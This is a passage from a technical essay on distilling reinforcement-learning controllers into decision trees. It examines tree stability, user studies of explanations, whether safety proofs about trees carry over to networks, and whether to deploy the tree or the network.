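Chance can also affect what a tree contains. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, distilled the same agents several times and compared the resulting trees. They used soft trees, in which each node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and sends the state left or right with some probability. They also tested their own design, the cascading decision tree, which combines the inputs into a few new features and then bases its decision on those.

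The distance between two trees is the average difference between each set of weights in one tree and the most similar set in the other. A distance of zero means that the weights are the same.

| Task and tree | Two distillations of one agent | Distilled tree and random tree | Distilled tree and the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, soft | 0.21 | 0.90 | |
| Pole balancing, cascading (smaller) | 0.07 | 1.05 | |
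| Pole balancing, cascading (larger) | 0.19 | 1.03 | |
| Lunar Lander, soft | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Lunar Lander, cascading (smaller) | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Lunar Lander, cascading (larger) | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The last column is possible because the Lunar Lander agent was a hand-written controller that Ding and colleagues could express as a tree. The distilled trees were about as far from that tree as from random trees. Over the same recorded episode, the importance of each input also differed considerably among three soft trees that matched the agent in 96% to 98% of test states.

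Soft trees are hard to read, so Ding and colleagues also converted them into ordinary trees that test one input at a time. On pole balancing, the conversion reduced the soft trees' accuracy from about 94% to 50%, no better than guessing between the two actions. The cascading trees lost less accuracy. Ding and colleagues concluded that imitation with trees is "not suitable for interpreting the original RL agent".

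Their evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The agents were hand-written rather than trained networks, and soft trees start from random weights, which CART does not use. Also, reversing all of a node's weights and swapping its branches doesn't change what the node does, but the distance measure treats the two versions as far apart. This flaw can't explain all the differences, because the importances still differed when Ding and colleagues measured how the trees' outputs responded to each input.

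When two inputs are almost equally good for CART's first split, a slightly different record can reverse their order, which may change every split below. *Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that people's understanding of a teacher may then depend more on the particular data than on the teacher.

The best reply is that a teacher can label as many inputs as the engineer wants, so the engineer can keep sampling until the same tree wins every time. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, turned this into a procedure. (Yunzhe Zhou is not the Zhou of the fidelity dilemma.) They fit many candidate trees to samples labeled by the teacher and group the trees by which input each split tests. Then they estimate the chance that a fresh sample would favor a different group. For a single rival, this chance falls below 5% when the number of samples exceeds

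$$n = \frac{2 \times 1.645^2 \times \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference in average error between the best tree and its rival, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference from one sample to another. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, about 2,200 samples are enough when $d$ is 0.01, and about 216,000 when $d$ is 0.001.

Researchers repeated the distillation 100 times on each of two medical datasets. With 1,000 samples, the most common tree appeared in 11% of repetitions on breast cancer data and 44% on mammography data. With up to 100,000 samples, those shares rose to 94% and 100%.

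This largely solves sampling noise for small trees. The trees had at most three levels, and the teachers were random forests that classified patients. Deeper trees are harder to stabilize because so many are possible. With 30 inputs, even a full three-level tree has about 22 billion ways to assign an input to each of its seven splits. For a controller, the samples also have to include enough of the states people ask about.

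Stability also doesn't prove that the tree's reasons are right. If one tree tests line A, another tests line C, and both match the network almost equally well, a large enough sample will always yield the same one. Readers would then never learn about the other tree, so I think the engineer should report it.

Later work has looked at other sources of instability. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that the field needs a fuller account of when a distilled tree's splits stabilize as the data grow. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) addresses a problem in training soft trees: when all the nodes train at once, a change near the top can alter what the lower nodes do. Adding nodes step by step avoids this, and with enough nodes the resulting trees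 came closer to their teacher's reward than full trees of the same size. Steadier training may also make repeated distillations more alike, but comparing rewards can't establish that.

### What people understand and what they trust

A faithful tree is useful only if it helps people understand the network. Researchers can measure understanding by asking people to predict what the network will do. Asking whether they trust the network or like the explanation doesn't measure understanding.

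In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Qian and colleagues, volunteers answered only four questions, all about the tree's actions rather than the network's, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The tree's inputs were 16 unnamed numbers computed from the screen, so a volunteer could correctly check whether feature 13 was at most 0.81 without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. The published questions use feature values in the thousands, but those in the paper's worked example for this tree are all below 20, so the volunteers may have seen a different tree. A more informative study would ask people to predict the network's action with and without the tree, including in states where the tree and the network disagree.

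Zhang and colleagues came closer to this. Their 29 participants watched a medic or an engineer move through a simulated disaster site, predicted its next action, read an explanation, and predicted again. Each explanation was either a plain listing of the tree's path or a text written by a human expert, a language model given the path, or a language model given only sample decisions.

People's odds of predicting correctly were 4 to 18 times as high with the language model's tree-based explanations as with no explanation, the plain listing, or the explanation based on sample decisions. The main text and the appendix assign these figures to different comparisons. If people were otherwise right 40% of the time, they would be right 73% to 92% of the time with the tree-based explanations. The difference between these explanations and the human expert's was not statistically significant.

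Participants did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to those based on sample decisions, even though the sample-based ones led to worse predictions. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also did not reliably notice when an explanation contained invented facts.

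Most participants were students. The system explains a decision only when the tree matches the agent, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of a wrong tree. It is also possible to predict an agent's moves without understanding its strategy. In a separate test, a language model that had seen sample decisions predicted the next move of an agent on a fixed route 65% of the time, but identified the agent's strategy only 5% of the time.

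Lakkaraju and Bastani showed that an explanation can raise trust in a bad model. They built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or commit a crime if released on bail, then constructed three high-fidelity explanations of it. Each of 41 law students saw either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

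| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Share who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with past jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each version had only about ten students, but the differences were very large. They appeared even though the researchers had warned the students that the explanations described correlations, not causes. A run-time check would not have helped much, since the most misleading explanation would have passed it in 98.2% of cases.

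Letting people ask questions may help more. Six other participants could explore the model, for instance by asking how it treats defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. The group was very small, but such questions are a natural way to find out whether an explanation has left something out.

Instability makes this problem worse. If repeated distillation produces ten trees with similar fidelity, an engineer may be tempted to choose the one that operators find most convincing. Operators will probably prefer a tree that tests line loadings to one that tests the clock, regardless of which the neural network uses.

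### What an explanation should state

Bewley argues that an explanation should make its uncertainties explicit. Here is an invented notice for the power grid:

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Network's action | Split the busbars at substation 5 |
| Tree's reason | Line A above 93%, line B in service |
| Coverage in alarms | Tree matched the network in 180 of 300 tested alarm states (60%); no explanation in the rest |
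| Other influences | With lines A and B held fixed, the network kept this action in 88% of trials |
| Effect of a change | Tree would stop splitting at 93%; network continues down to 90% |
| Stability | 31 of 50 refitted trees also tested line A first |
| Not tested | States with two or more lines out of service |

During an alarm, an operator may have time to read only the top two rows, so the rest can be one click away. If the current state falls into an untested category, the warning should appear at the top, because a tree produces an equally convincing path for every state, including states unlike any in its record.

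The notice gives coverage rather than accuracy because every explanation that passes the run-time check has the right action, so accuracy would always be a useless 100%. It would also help to give the test results for the leaf that produced the explanation, because a tree with good overall fidelity can have a leaf that the engineer tested on only three states. Engineers have to repeat all of these tests when they retrain the network, even if the new network earns the same return.

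## What a proof about the tree shows about the network

Some engineers keep the network in service but verify the tree, because trees are much easier to verify. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that checking even a single decision of a network can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. The tree still serves as an account of the network, but for a verification program instead of an operator.

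### The missing premise

The argument for this practice usually runs as follows:

1. The tree is safe. From every permitted starting state, it never causes a blackout.
2. The tree resembles the network. The two agree in, say, 98% of tested states.
3. Therefore the network is safe.

A proof about the tree doesn't prove the same thing about the network. Suppose a program proves that the tree for the small grid always splits the busbars in time. If the network does nothing in one rare kind of overload, the grid can still black out under the network's control, and you couldn't tell this from the 98% figure.

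The argument becomes valid under the stronger premise that the network chooses the same action as the tree in every state the tree can reach from the permitted starts. From the same starting state, both controllers then take the same action and face the same possible next states at every step until the run ends. They may still choose different actions in states the tree cannot reach.

A weaker premise is also enough, namely that the network's action always leads to another state from which the tree is provably safe, even when it differs from the tree's action. But proving this requires checking the network's action wherever the two might differ.

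Perfect agreement on test data does not establish either premise. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a short program that imitates the part of a language model that selects single or double quotation marks. The program matched the model on every example in the dataset, but a solver found a three-symbol input for which the model produced a single quotation mark and the program produced a double one. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) likewise does not treat its proofs about controllers extracted from networks as proofs about the networks themselves. Extending the proofs to the networks requires further assumptions, which no finite set of experiments can establish alone.

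### Five drones and eighteen properties

Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal drew conclusions about neural networks from proofs about decision trees in their drone study, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. Five simulated drones move around a grid of 20 by 20 cells and have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 messages to nearby drones. Neural networks control the drones, and the trees distilled from those networks chose the same action in 97.9% of held-out states.

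Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems with random behavior. A joint model of all five drones would have been too large, so they analyzed two drones at a time and represented the other three as random processes, with frequencies estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. The sum of the ten pairs' collision probabilities is an upper limit on the probability of any collision in the group, provided the pair probabilities are right. The model also sometimes replaces each leaf's action with a random one, to reflect how often that leaf failed to match the network.

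They checked 18 properties, such as "the probability of a collision during a run is at most 1%". Sixteen passed, including all five safety properties. They then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared six of the results:

| Event during a run | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | at most 1% |
| Drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | at most 5% |
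| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | at least 95% |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% | at least 95% |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% | at least 50% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | at least 75% |

The trees' and networks' safety results differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, and their task-completion results by up to 4.4. The networks did better on all six. Farooq and Iqbal say the safety differences lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each difference exceeds the margin they list for it. The difference is 0.1 points against a margin of 0.09 for collisions, and 0.6 against 0.29 for keeping their distance. The trees therefore appear to be slightly less safe than the networks.

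The count of 16 is also doubtful. One property that passed requires at least a 70% chance of capturing three or more targets. Another, which failed at 43.8%, requires a 50% chance of capturing all of them. With three targets and the same 200-step limit, these are the same event, so the two results conflict.

To explain why the safety results were so close, Farooq and Iqbal looked at where the trees and networks disagreed. 68% of disagreements occurred in crowded areas and only 7% within two cells of another drone. The 7% is hard to interpret without knowing how common such close encounters are. If they make up 7% of all states, the disagreement rate there equals the overall rate of 2.1%. If they make up only 1%, the rate is about 15%, which would be alarming.

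### Two hundred chances to disagree

The study also includes a formal bound on how much less safe the network can be:

$$p_{\text{network}} \leq p_{\text{tree}} + H\varepsilon$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a collision during a run, $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement rate. The bound holds because a run of the tree and a run of the network with the same start and the same chance events are identical until the first disagreement. The probability of at least one disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$, and in the worst case every run with a disagreement ends in a collision.

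With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, $H\varepsilon$ is 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound is useless here, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. Certifying the 1% collision limit would require

$$0.003 + 200\,\varepsilon \leq 0.01, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \leq 0.000035$$

The required disagreement rate is 0.0035%, or one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions. The measured rate was 2.1%, or about 420 mismatches in the 20,000 held-out states, which is 600 times as high. Larger trees hardly help, since going from 15 levels to 20 lowered the rate only to 1.7%. Demonstrating the required rate by testing would take about 86,000 independent states without a mismatch.

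Even if we count only the disagreements near other drones, the bound is too weak to be useful. Those disagreements occur in about 0.15% of states, which still allows a collision probability of nearly 30%. Leaving out the other disagreements would also be a mistake, because an early wrong turn in open space can bring two drones together later.

The rate $\varepsilon$ must also be an average over the steps of complete runs, with the same distribution of starting positions as in the proof. The runs can come from either the tree or the network, because the two are identical up to the first disagreement. A rate from a filtered record, such as grid states with a line above 85% of its limit, cannot be used in the formula. The drones started at random positions, and Farooq and Iqbal note that their results do not cover other starts, such as all the drones in one corner.

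For a group of drones, a single wrong action is enough to make the runs diverge. If five drones err independently, all of them match their trees in only

$$0.979^5 \approx 0.90$$

or 90% of steps. The bound for the group must use the other 10%, which raises $H\varepsilon$ from 4.2 to about 20. If the errors were also independent from step to step, fewer than one full-length run in a billion would be free of disagreement. The errors probably aren't independent, since they cluster in crowded areas. Joint agreement could be as high as 97.9% if all five drones always erred together, or as low as 89.5% if no two ever did. To certify the limit without knowing which, each drone would have to disagree with its tree in at most 0.0007% of states.

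### An error estimate above the limit

There is also a problem with the claim that the trees themselves are safe. With seven drones there are 21 pairs, and their collision probabilities add up to 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal put the error from estimating the other drones' behavior at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair. They calculate a worst-case total of

$$21 \times 0.08 = 1.68$$

percentage points and conclude that the group stays well below the 1% limit. But 1.68 is already above the limit, and adding the 0.41 gives 2.09%. Even for five drones, the same calculation gives 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1%.

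The 0.08 may be the wrong number to multiply, because it is the change in the whole group's collision probability when half as much data was used. Single pairs had probabilities of only 0.008% to 0.042%. If 0.08 applies to the total, the result for seven drones is about 0.49%, comfortably within the limit. However, one comparison with half the data does not establish the largest possible error.

Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their figures are guaranteed upper limits. They suggest replacing each estimated frequency with an interval, which they expect would raise the five-drone figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The intervals would make the result for the trees more trustworthy but would not help show that it also holds for the networks.

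### Converting a network exactly

An exact conversion removes the disagreement between tree and network. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert networks made of ReLU units, a common type that outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Once the signs of these sums are fixed, the rest of the network's computation is linear, so a tree can test the signs one by one and then compare the actions' scores.

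Their smallest example has one hidden unit and three actions, whose scores are 0.001, 0 and $\max(0, x_1)$. The network takes the action with the highest score. The equivalent tree has three leaves:

```
x1 at most 0?
├── yes: action 1
└── no:  x1 at most 0.001?
         ├── yes: action 1
         └── no:  action 3
```

For larger networks, the method uses linear programming to leave out branches that no input can reach. Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action for every input, so anything proved about the tree also holds for the network. On a real computer, rounding could still make the two differ very close to a boundary. Chang and colleagues recommend using the tree for verification and the network for control.

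Converting each network to a tree took less than a minute. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for the hill-climbing car, and up to twice as fast for balancing a pole. Even so, when a whole run was encoded as one problem, verifying the network with a single hidden unit took more than 60,000 seconds for runs longer than 38 steps, and verifying its three-leaf tree took that long for runs longer than 64. For the pole, no controller could be verified this way beyond 10 steps. Checking the run in short stages covered more steps, but it overestimates which states the system can reach, so it can raise false alarms. The experiments used the paper's own solver, and a fuller comparison with the best network verifiers was left for later.

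The trees also grow quickly with the number of inputs. Doubling the width of one hidden layer multiplies the limit on the tree's size by 4 for two inputs, by 16 for four, and by about $10^{15}$ for fifty. The trees are also hard to read because a single test can involve every input, which might mean fifty measurements on a power grid.

An exact tree could nevertheless help an engineer check a readable one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that a program can compare two trees efficiently by inspecting their leaves. For each pair of leaves, one from each tree, that give different actions, the program checks whether any state reaches both. An exact tree with 300 leaves and a readable tree with 20 have at most 6,000 such pairs. The check finds every region where the readable tree chooses a different action from the network, including states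 that no simulation has visited. Comparing a tree with a forest is much harder.

If two controllers are exactly equivalent, every property of one's behavior, including its safety, also holds for the other. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) constructs a network equivalent to a PID controller, a standard industrial controller that responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. On eight simulated systems, the two controllers' outputs differed by no more than about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. Quantities calculated from their runs, such as mechanical energy, therefore also matched.

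If the two models are not equivalent, the engineer can store the correct outputs for the inputs where they differ. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this for aircraft collision avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, where a network compresses a large table of prescribed maneuvers. They compared each of the nine networks that give vertical advice with the table at all of its roughly 4 million points. The networks matched the table at 97% or more of the points, and a small extra table holds the correct answers for the rest. The combined system therefore matches the table at every point, but the comparison does not cover aircraft positions between the points. Correcting a network in this way to match a verified tree would produce a controller that acts exactly like the tree, so the engineer might as well run the tree.

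### Distillation with a guarantee

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, defines what it would mean for a distillation method to come with a guarantee. Let $f$ be the network, $g$ the distilled model and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of inputs. For every network in some class and every $\mathcal{D}$, the method must satisfy

$$\Pr\left[\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[g(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon\right] \geq 1 - \delta$$

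The inner probability is the disagreement rate. The outer one allows for an unlucky sample, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the method achieves the target rate at least 95% of the time.

Boix-Adserà proves that an efficient algorithm can do this for decision trees under two conditions. First, the network must already compute a decision tree over yes-or-no inputs. Second, for each path from the tree's root, some weighted sum of the outputs of the network's internal units must equal 1 when the input passes all the tests on the path and 0 otherwise. The algorithm uses these sums to recover the tree. For general input distributions, its running time can double with each additional level of the tree.

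Such a guarantee would fit directly into the drone bound. When a perfect copy exists, the number of samples needed is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.000035$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 86,000 times a constant, which is affordable in a simulator. (This result concerns only the number of samples and does not provide a fast algorithm.)

The guarantee's conditions are hard to meet. Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on networks trained to learn a decision tree, but a network trained to control a power grid is unlikely to compute a small tree exactly. The guarantee also applies to an average over $\mathcal{D}$, so it can hide errors in rare emergencies, as the agreement rate can.

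### Bounding the difference between two models

Even when two models differ, a program may be able to prove that their outputs are always close. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, combine a large and a small network into one that outputs the difference between theirs, then compute an upper bound on that difference over all permitted inputs. If the small network's outputs always stay farther than this bound from any unsafe output, the large network is also safe.

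Xiang and Shao tried this on 27 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The safety property was that the network orders a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For 18 networks, proving the small version safe also proved the original safe. The other nine were undecided, so Xiang and Shao checked those originals directly and found that six were safe and three were not. Checking the small networks took at most 1.3 seconds each, compared with up to 504 for the originals. But calculating the limit also requires analyzing the large network, so the method saves the most time when one limit is used for many properties.

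A small difference in scores can change the action. If each score can be off by at most $e$, the best action's score may drop by $e$ while another's rises by $e$. The choice is certain to stay the same only if the winning margin is more than $2e$. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) applies this rule to individual inputs in three tasks. The rule certified 80% to 96% of the inputs, and the fitted model and the network agreed on all of those. They also agreed on about 80% of the rest, so failing the test does not mean the actions differ.

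Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) show in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that proving two networks always choose the same action belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method. Their program tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the idea with two copies of the same network. The difference starts at zero and stays zero at every layer, which proves that the outputs are equal.

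Tracking the difference made it much faster to prove that outputs are close, with a median speed-up of more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons. It did not help prove that the actions are the same, so Teuber and colleagues propose a guarantee that depends on the network's confidence in its choice. In control, this guarantee may not cover emergencies that were rare in the network's training, because the network may be least confident there. Their method also works best when the two networks have similar weights, for example when one is a copy of the other with some connections removed, but a tree has no layers to match with the network's.

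An ordinary decision tree allows a more direct approach. The states that reach a leaf form a box, such as "line A above 93%, line B in service". Programs that check single decisions can search this box for a state in which the network chooses a different action from the tree. If they find one, the engineer can divide the box and search again, until the regions where the two may disagree are small. The safety proof can then allow any action in those regions. If the tree is still safe, so is the network, because the proof covers whatever the network does there.

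### When simulation agrees with the proof

The drone study has no such proof about the networks, but it does have evidence from simulating them. They collided in about 20 of 10,000 episodes (0.2%), which puts the true collision probability below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This result directly supports the 1% limit for the networks and does not depend on the distilled tree.

The trees' figure of 0.3% is a second estimate from a different model. The two figures are close, which makes a gross error in either less likely, but the calculation for the trees is still not a proof about the networks. A proof about a tree would be most valuable for accidents too rare to appear in simulations, but their rarity also means that simulations can't be used to test whether the result also holds for the network.

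Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, show how much simulations can miss. The networks they studied imitate a large table of collision-avoidance maneuvers. Bak and Tran worked backward from collisions to look for initial positions from which the networks would steer the aircraft into one. They usually found such a position in less than a minute, even though they assumed perfect sensors and another aircraft that flew straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of danger when the network turned it back into the other aircraft's path.

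They also ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. When the two aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch averaged 17 collisions. When their relative altitude was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. An engineer who ran one of those batches would probably have concluded that the system was safe.

For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran obtained a proof after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. It covers the networks themselves and the movement of both aircraft, checked once a second, but it applies to a controller that rounds its measurements before passing them to the network. An engineer who relies on the proof has to keep that rounding step.

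## Which policy to put in service

An engineer with a trained network and a tree distilled from it can let either one control the system, or run both and use one to check the other.

### The argument for the tree

The argument for running the tree has three premises:

1. The policy that people check should be the policy that acts.
2. People, or verification programs, can check the tree.
3. The tree controls the system well enough.

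The best-known defense of the first premise is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It argues against making decisions such as bail and medical treatment with a complicated model and fitting a second model to explain it. An explanation that was faithful everywhere would be the model itself, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and people who don't know where can trust neither the explanation nor the model, even if the two agree 90% of the time. They also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

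The first half of this argument needs only a small qualification, because the exact trees of Chang and colleagues match their networks in every state but can be much too large to read. If a tree is readable and matches everywhere, there is no reason to keep the network. The second half is weaker, because a program can compare the tree's action with the network's at every step and flag any difference, though it can't detect when the tree gives a wrong reason for the network's action. The premise is most convincing when the check is a safety proof, since proving the tree safe doesn't show that a network that acts differently is safe.

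The second and third premises have to hold for the same tree, which is harder than satisfying each separately. For balancing a pole, Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score with a tree of only three nodes. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, their tree earned a return of 4,014, only 4% below the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. Nobody could read a tree that size from end to end, and they did not try to prove it safe.

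The broad comparison by Kohler and colleagues shows a similar pattern. On simple control tasks, the distilled policies almost always matched their networks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, and none solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs and 18 actions. These averages understate what the best readable policy can do, because they include many policies that the researchers deliberately kept tiny. No type of policy was best on every task. The best compromise between simplicity and return was a tree in Pong and a small network in Lunar Lander.

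The form of the readable policy also matters, so a poor result from a rule list is weak evidence that the network is indispensable. On the pole-balancing task, Garrido-Merchán's rule lists earned less than ordinary CART and VIPER trees in all fifteen training runs, by typical margins of 78.5 and 76.2 points out of 500. Those margins average over coarse and fine lists. The finest lists earned about 480, compared with 490 for the networks. Placing the thresholds where a tree would put them did not close the gap with the trees. Garrido-Merchán suspects that the lists do worse because their rules cannot share tests as a tree's branches do.

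Rudin disputes that readable models must perform worse, at least when the inputs are meaningful measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions considerably. She concedes that some field may require an unreadable model, though she has not encountered one. Her examples are all predictions, whereas a controller's errors can compound. These examples are therefore a reason to look for a readable controller, but not to assume that it will match the network.

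### Trees trained without a teacher

A readable controller can also be trained directly on reward, without distillation. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) starts with a single-leaf tree that gives every action the same probability and lets it control the simulator for 10,000 steps. A separate network estimates which actions turned out better than expected. The method then raises the target probabilities of those actions, lowers the others, and fits a new tree to the targets. If the new tree improves the training objective, it replaces the old one. After up to 1,500 rounds, the engineer keeps the best tree found, with one action per leaf, and discards the network.

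They compared these trees with VIPER trees on 17 tasks, with a limit of 16 leaves. The directly trained tree had the higher average return on seven tasks and the VIPER tree on ten. Here are four of the tasks (higher numbers are better):

| Task | Tree trained directly | VIPER tree | VIPER's teacher | Network trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 493.8 | 367.1 | 305.6 | 492.6 |
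| Crossing a hazardous 3D grid | 49.3 | 0 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Crossing a slippery 12 × 12 maze | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −628 | −207 | −154 | −149 |

In the 3D grid, VIPER's teacher never learned the task, so VIPER had no useful policy to copy. In the maze, the teacher was good, and the tree distilled from it was far better than the directly trained one. Each figure averages only three training runs, and some vary a lot between runs, but the differences in these two tasks are large.

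A tree trained directly has no fidelity gap because it has no teacher. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* also avoids the gap, but it trains a network. During training, the controller can either take a real action or compare one measurement with a threshold, which incurs a small penalty. Its choices can depend only on the results of the comparisons so far. Each comparison therefore corresponds to a test in a tree, and the engineer can read off a tree exactly equivalent to the trained network.

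Direct training doesn't always work. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) reports that many attempts to directly train a simple linear formula to keep a pendulum upright with limited force failed, but imitating a network quickly produced one. A teacher can therefore be useful even if the engineer plans to discard it.

According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin has proposed that nobody should deploy an unreadable model for high-stakes decisions without proving that no readable model has similar accuracy. This would rule out nearly all unreadable models, because it is extremely hard to prove that no good decision tree exists. It would be more practical to require the engineer to try several kinds of readable policy, including at least one trained without the network, before concluding that the network is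 necessary.

### The argument for the network

The argument for keeping the network in service also has three premises:

1. The network controls the system better than the tree.
2. It acts correctly in some rare states where the tree does not.
3. An imperfect explanation with known limits is good enough for the operators.

The first premise has good evidence in some systems. Zhu and colleagues compared short, verified programs with the networks they imitated on 15 control problems, with a safety check on each network. The program took longer to bring the system to a steady state in all 15. For cooling a data center, the program took 40.1 steps on average and the network took 14.6. A step in these simulations lasts a hundredth of a second, so the difference is about a quarter of a second, which may not matter. On the pole-balancing problem, the difference was about 12 seconds.

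These programs were much simpler than most trees, and each had to pass a safety proof, so the comparison may exaggerate what a tree would lose. An engineer also can't assume that the network is better overall. Without the safety check, the networks entered unsafe states in eight of the 15 problems, and on the simulated power grid the tree outlasted its half-trained teacher.

The second premise is plausible because small trees tend to fail in rare cases that the network handles, as VIPER's tree did in toy Pong. But an engineer who finds such a case can often add a branch for it. Suppose the network relieves 95 of 100 staged emergencies on the grid and the tree relieves 80. With ten emergencies a year, there would be 0.5 blackouts under the network and 2 under the tree. If most of the tree's extra failures are overloads on line C, a new test on line C might remove most of the difference.

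The premise therefore matters most for emergencies that nobody has identified. Nobody can have tested the network in those either, and its high return in ordinary operation is not evidence that it would respond well.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how operators use the explanation. A tree that matches the network in 98% of states can help them learn the network's routine behavior. It is less useful for deciding whether to override the network during an alarm, when the tree may match the network much less often and a refitted tree might give a different reason.

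Operators also need to combine the controller's decision with information it doesn't have. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts. It leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not realize this. On a power grid, a repair crew might be working near line B. An operator can see that none of the tree's tests account for the crew if the tree is in control, but can't be sure what the network takes into account if the tree only approximates it.

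### A verified program that can override the network

Zhu and colleagues keep the network's performance without having to trust it. They first distill the network into a simple program, then look for a set of states that the program provably never leaves. They describe this set with a function $E$ that meets three conditions:

$$E(s) > 0 \quad \text{for every unsafe state}$$

$$E(s) \leq 0 \quad \text{for every starting state}$$

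$$E(s') \leq E(s) \quad \text{for every step from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under the program}$$

Under the program, $E$ starts at or below zero and never increases, so the system can't reach an unsafe state. If no single formula works for all starting states, the method divides the states among several formulas.

In operation, the network proposes an action $\pi(s)$, and a model $f$ predicts the next state. The system then uses

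$$a = \begin{cases} \pi(s) & \text{if } E(f(s, \pi(s))) \leq 0 \\ P(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $P(s)$ is the program's action. If the network's action would leave the safe set, the program's action replaces it and keeps the system inside. The guarantee holds however badly the program imitates the network, because the check applies to every action the network proposes. This arrangement satisfies the first premise of the argument for the tree in a different way: the network acts, but only after a check.

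In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps for each problem, the check prevented every failure. Here are some of the results:

| Problem | Failures without the check | Overrides with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center cooling | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 |
| Balancing a pole | 47 | 1,799 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 |
| Oscillator with a filter | 371 | 93,703 |

Even for the oscillator, overrides affected less than 2% of the five million steps. The check increased running time by 2% to 10% in most cases and by 21% for the oscillator.

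About a quarter of the oscillator's overrides were unnecessary because the network's action would not have caused a failure. A more flexible formula for $E$ can enclose a larger safe set and so reduce such overrides, but it takes longer to compute. For a self-driving car, one such formula cut overrides by only 4% and raised the added running time from 7% to 27%.

The method is also useful when the safety limits change. When Zhu and colleagues tightened the limits on a pendulum's swing, the old network violated them in 41 of 1,000 runs. They kept the network and fitted a new program to the new limits. The program prevented all of the violations and overrode the network 414 times in five million decisions.

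The prediction and the proof both depend on the model $f$. If a real pendulum is heavier than the modeled one, both may be wrong, so the backup can fail at the same time as the check. The method can allow for disturbances, but only within estimated limits. The largest problem it was tested on had 18 variables, and finding a suitable $E$ for a whole power grid would be much harder.

### Disagreement as an alarm

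Without such a proof, an engineer can still run the tree beside the network and treat disagreement as a warning, but most warnings will be false. If the two disagree in 2% of states, a grid with five-minute steps produces about 2,100 warnings a year, or six a day. If the network makes one dangerous error a year and the tree disagrees with it, only one of those warnings is useful, and operators would soon learn to ignore them.

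A simulator can do the first screening. It tries both actions and alerts the operators only if the network's action leads to an overload that the tree's action avoids. This takes about 4,200 short simulations a year. Trying all 219 actions of the grid controller by Dmitruka and Freivalds at every step would take 23 million.

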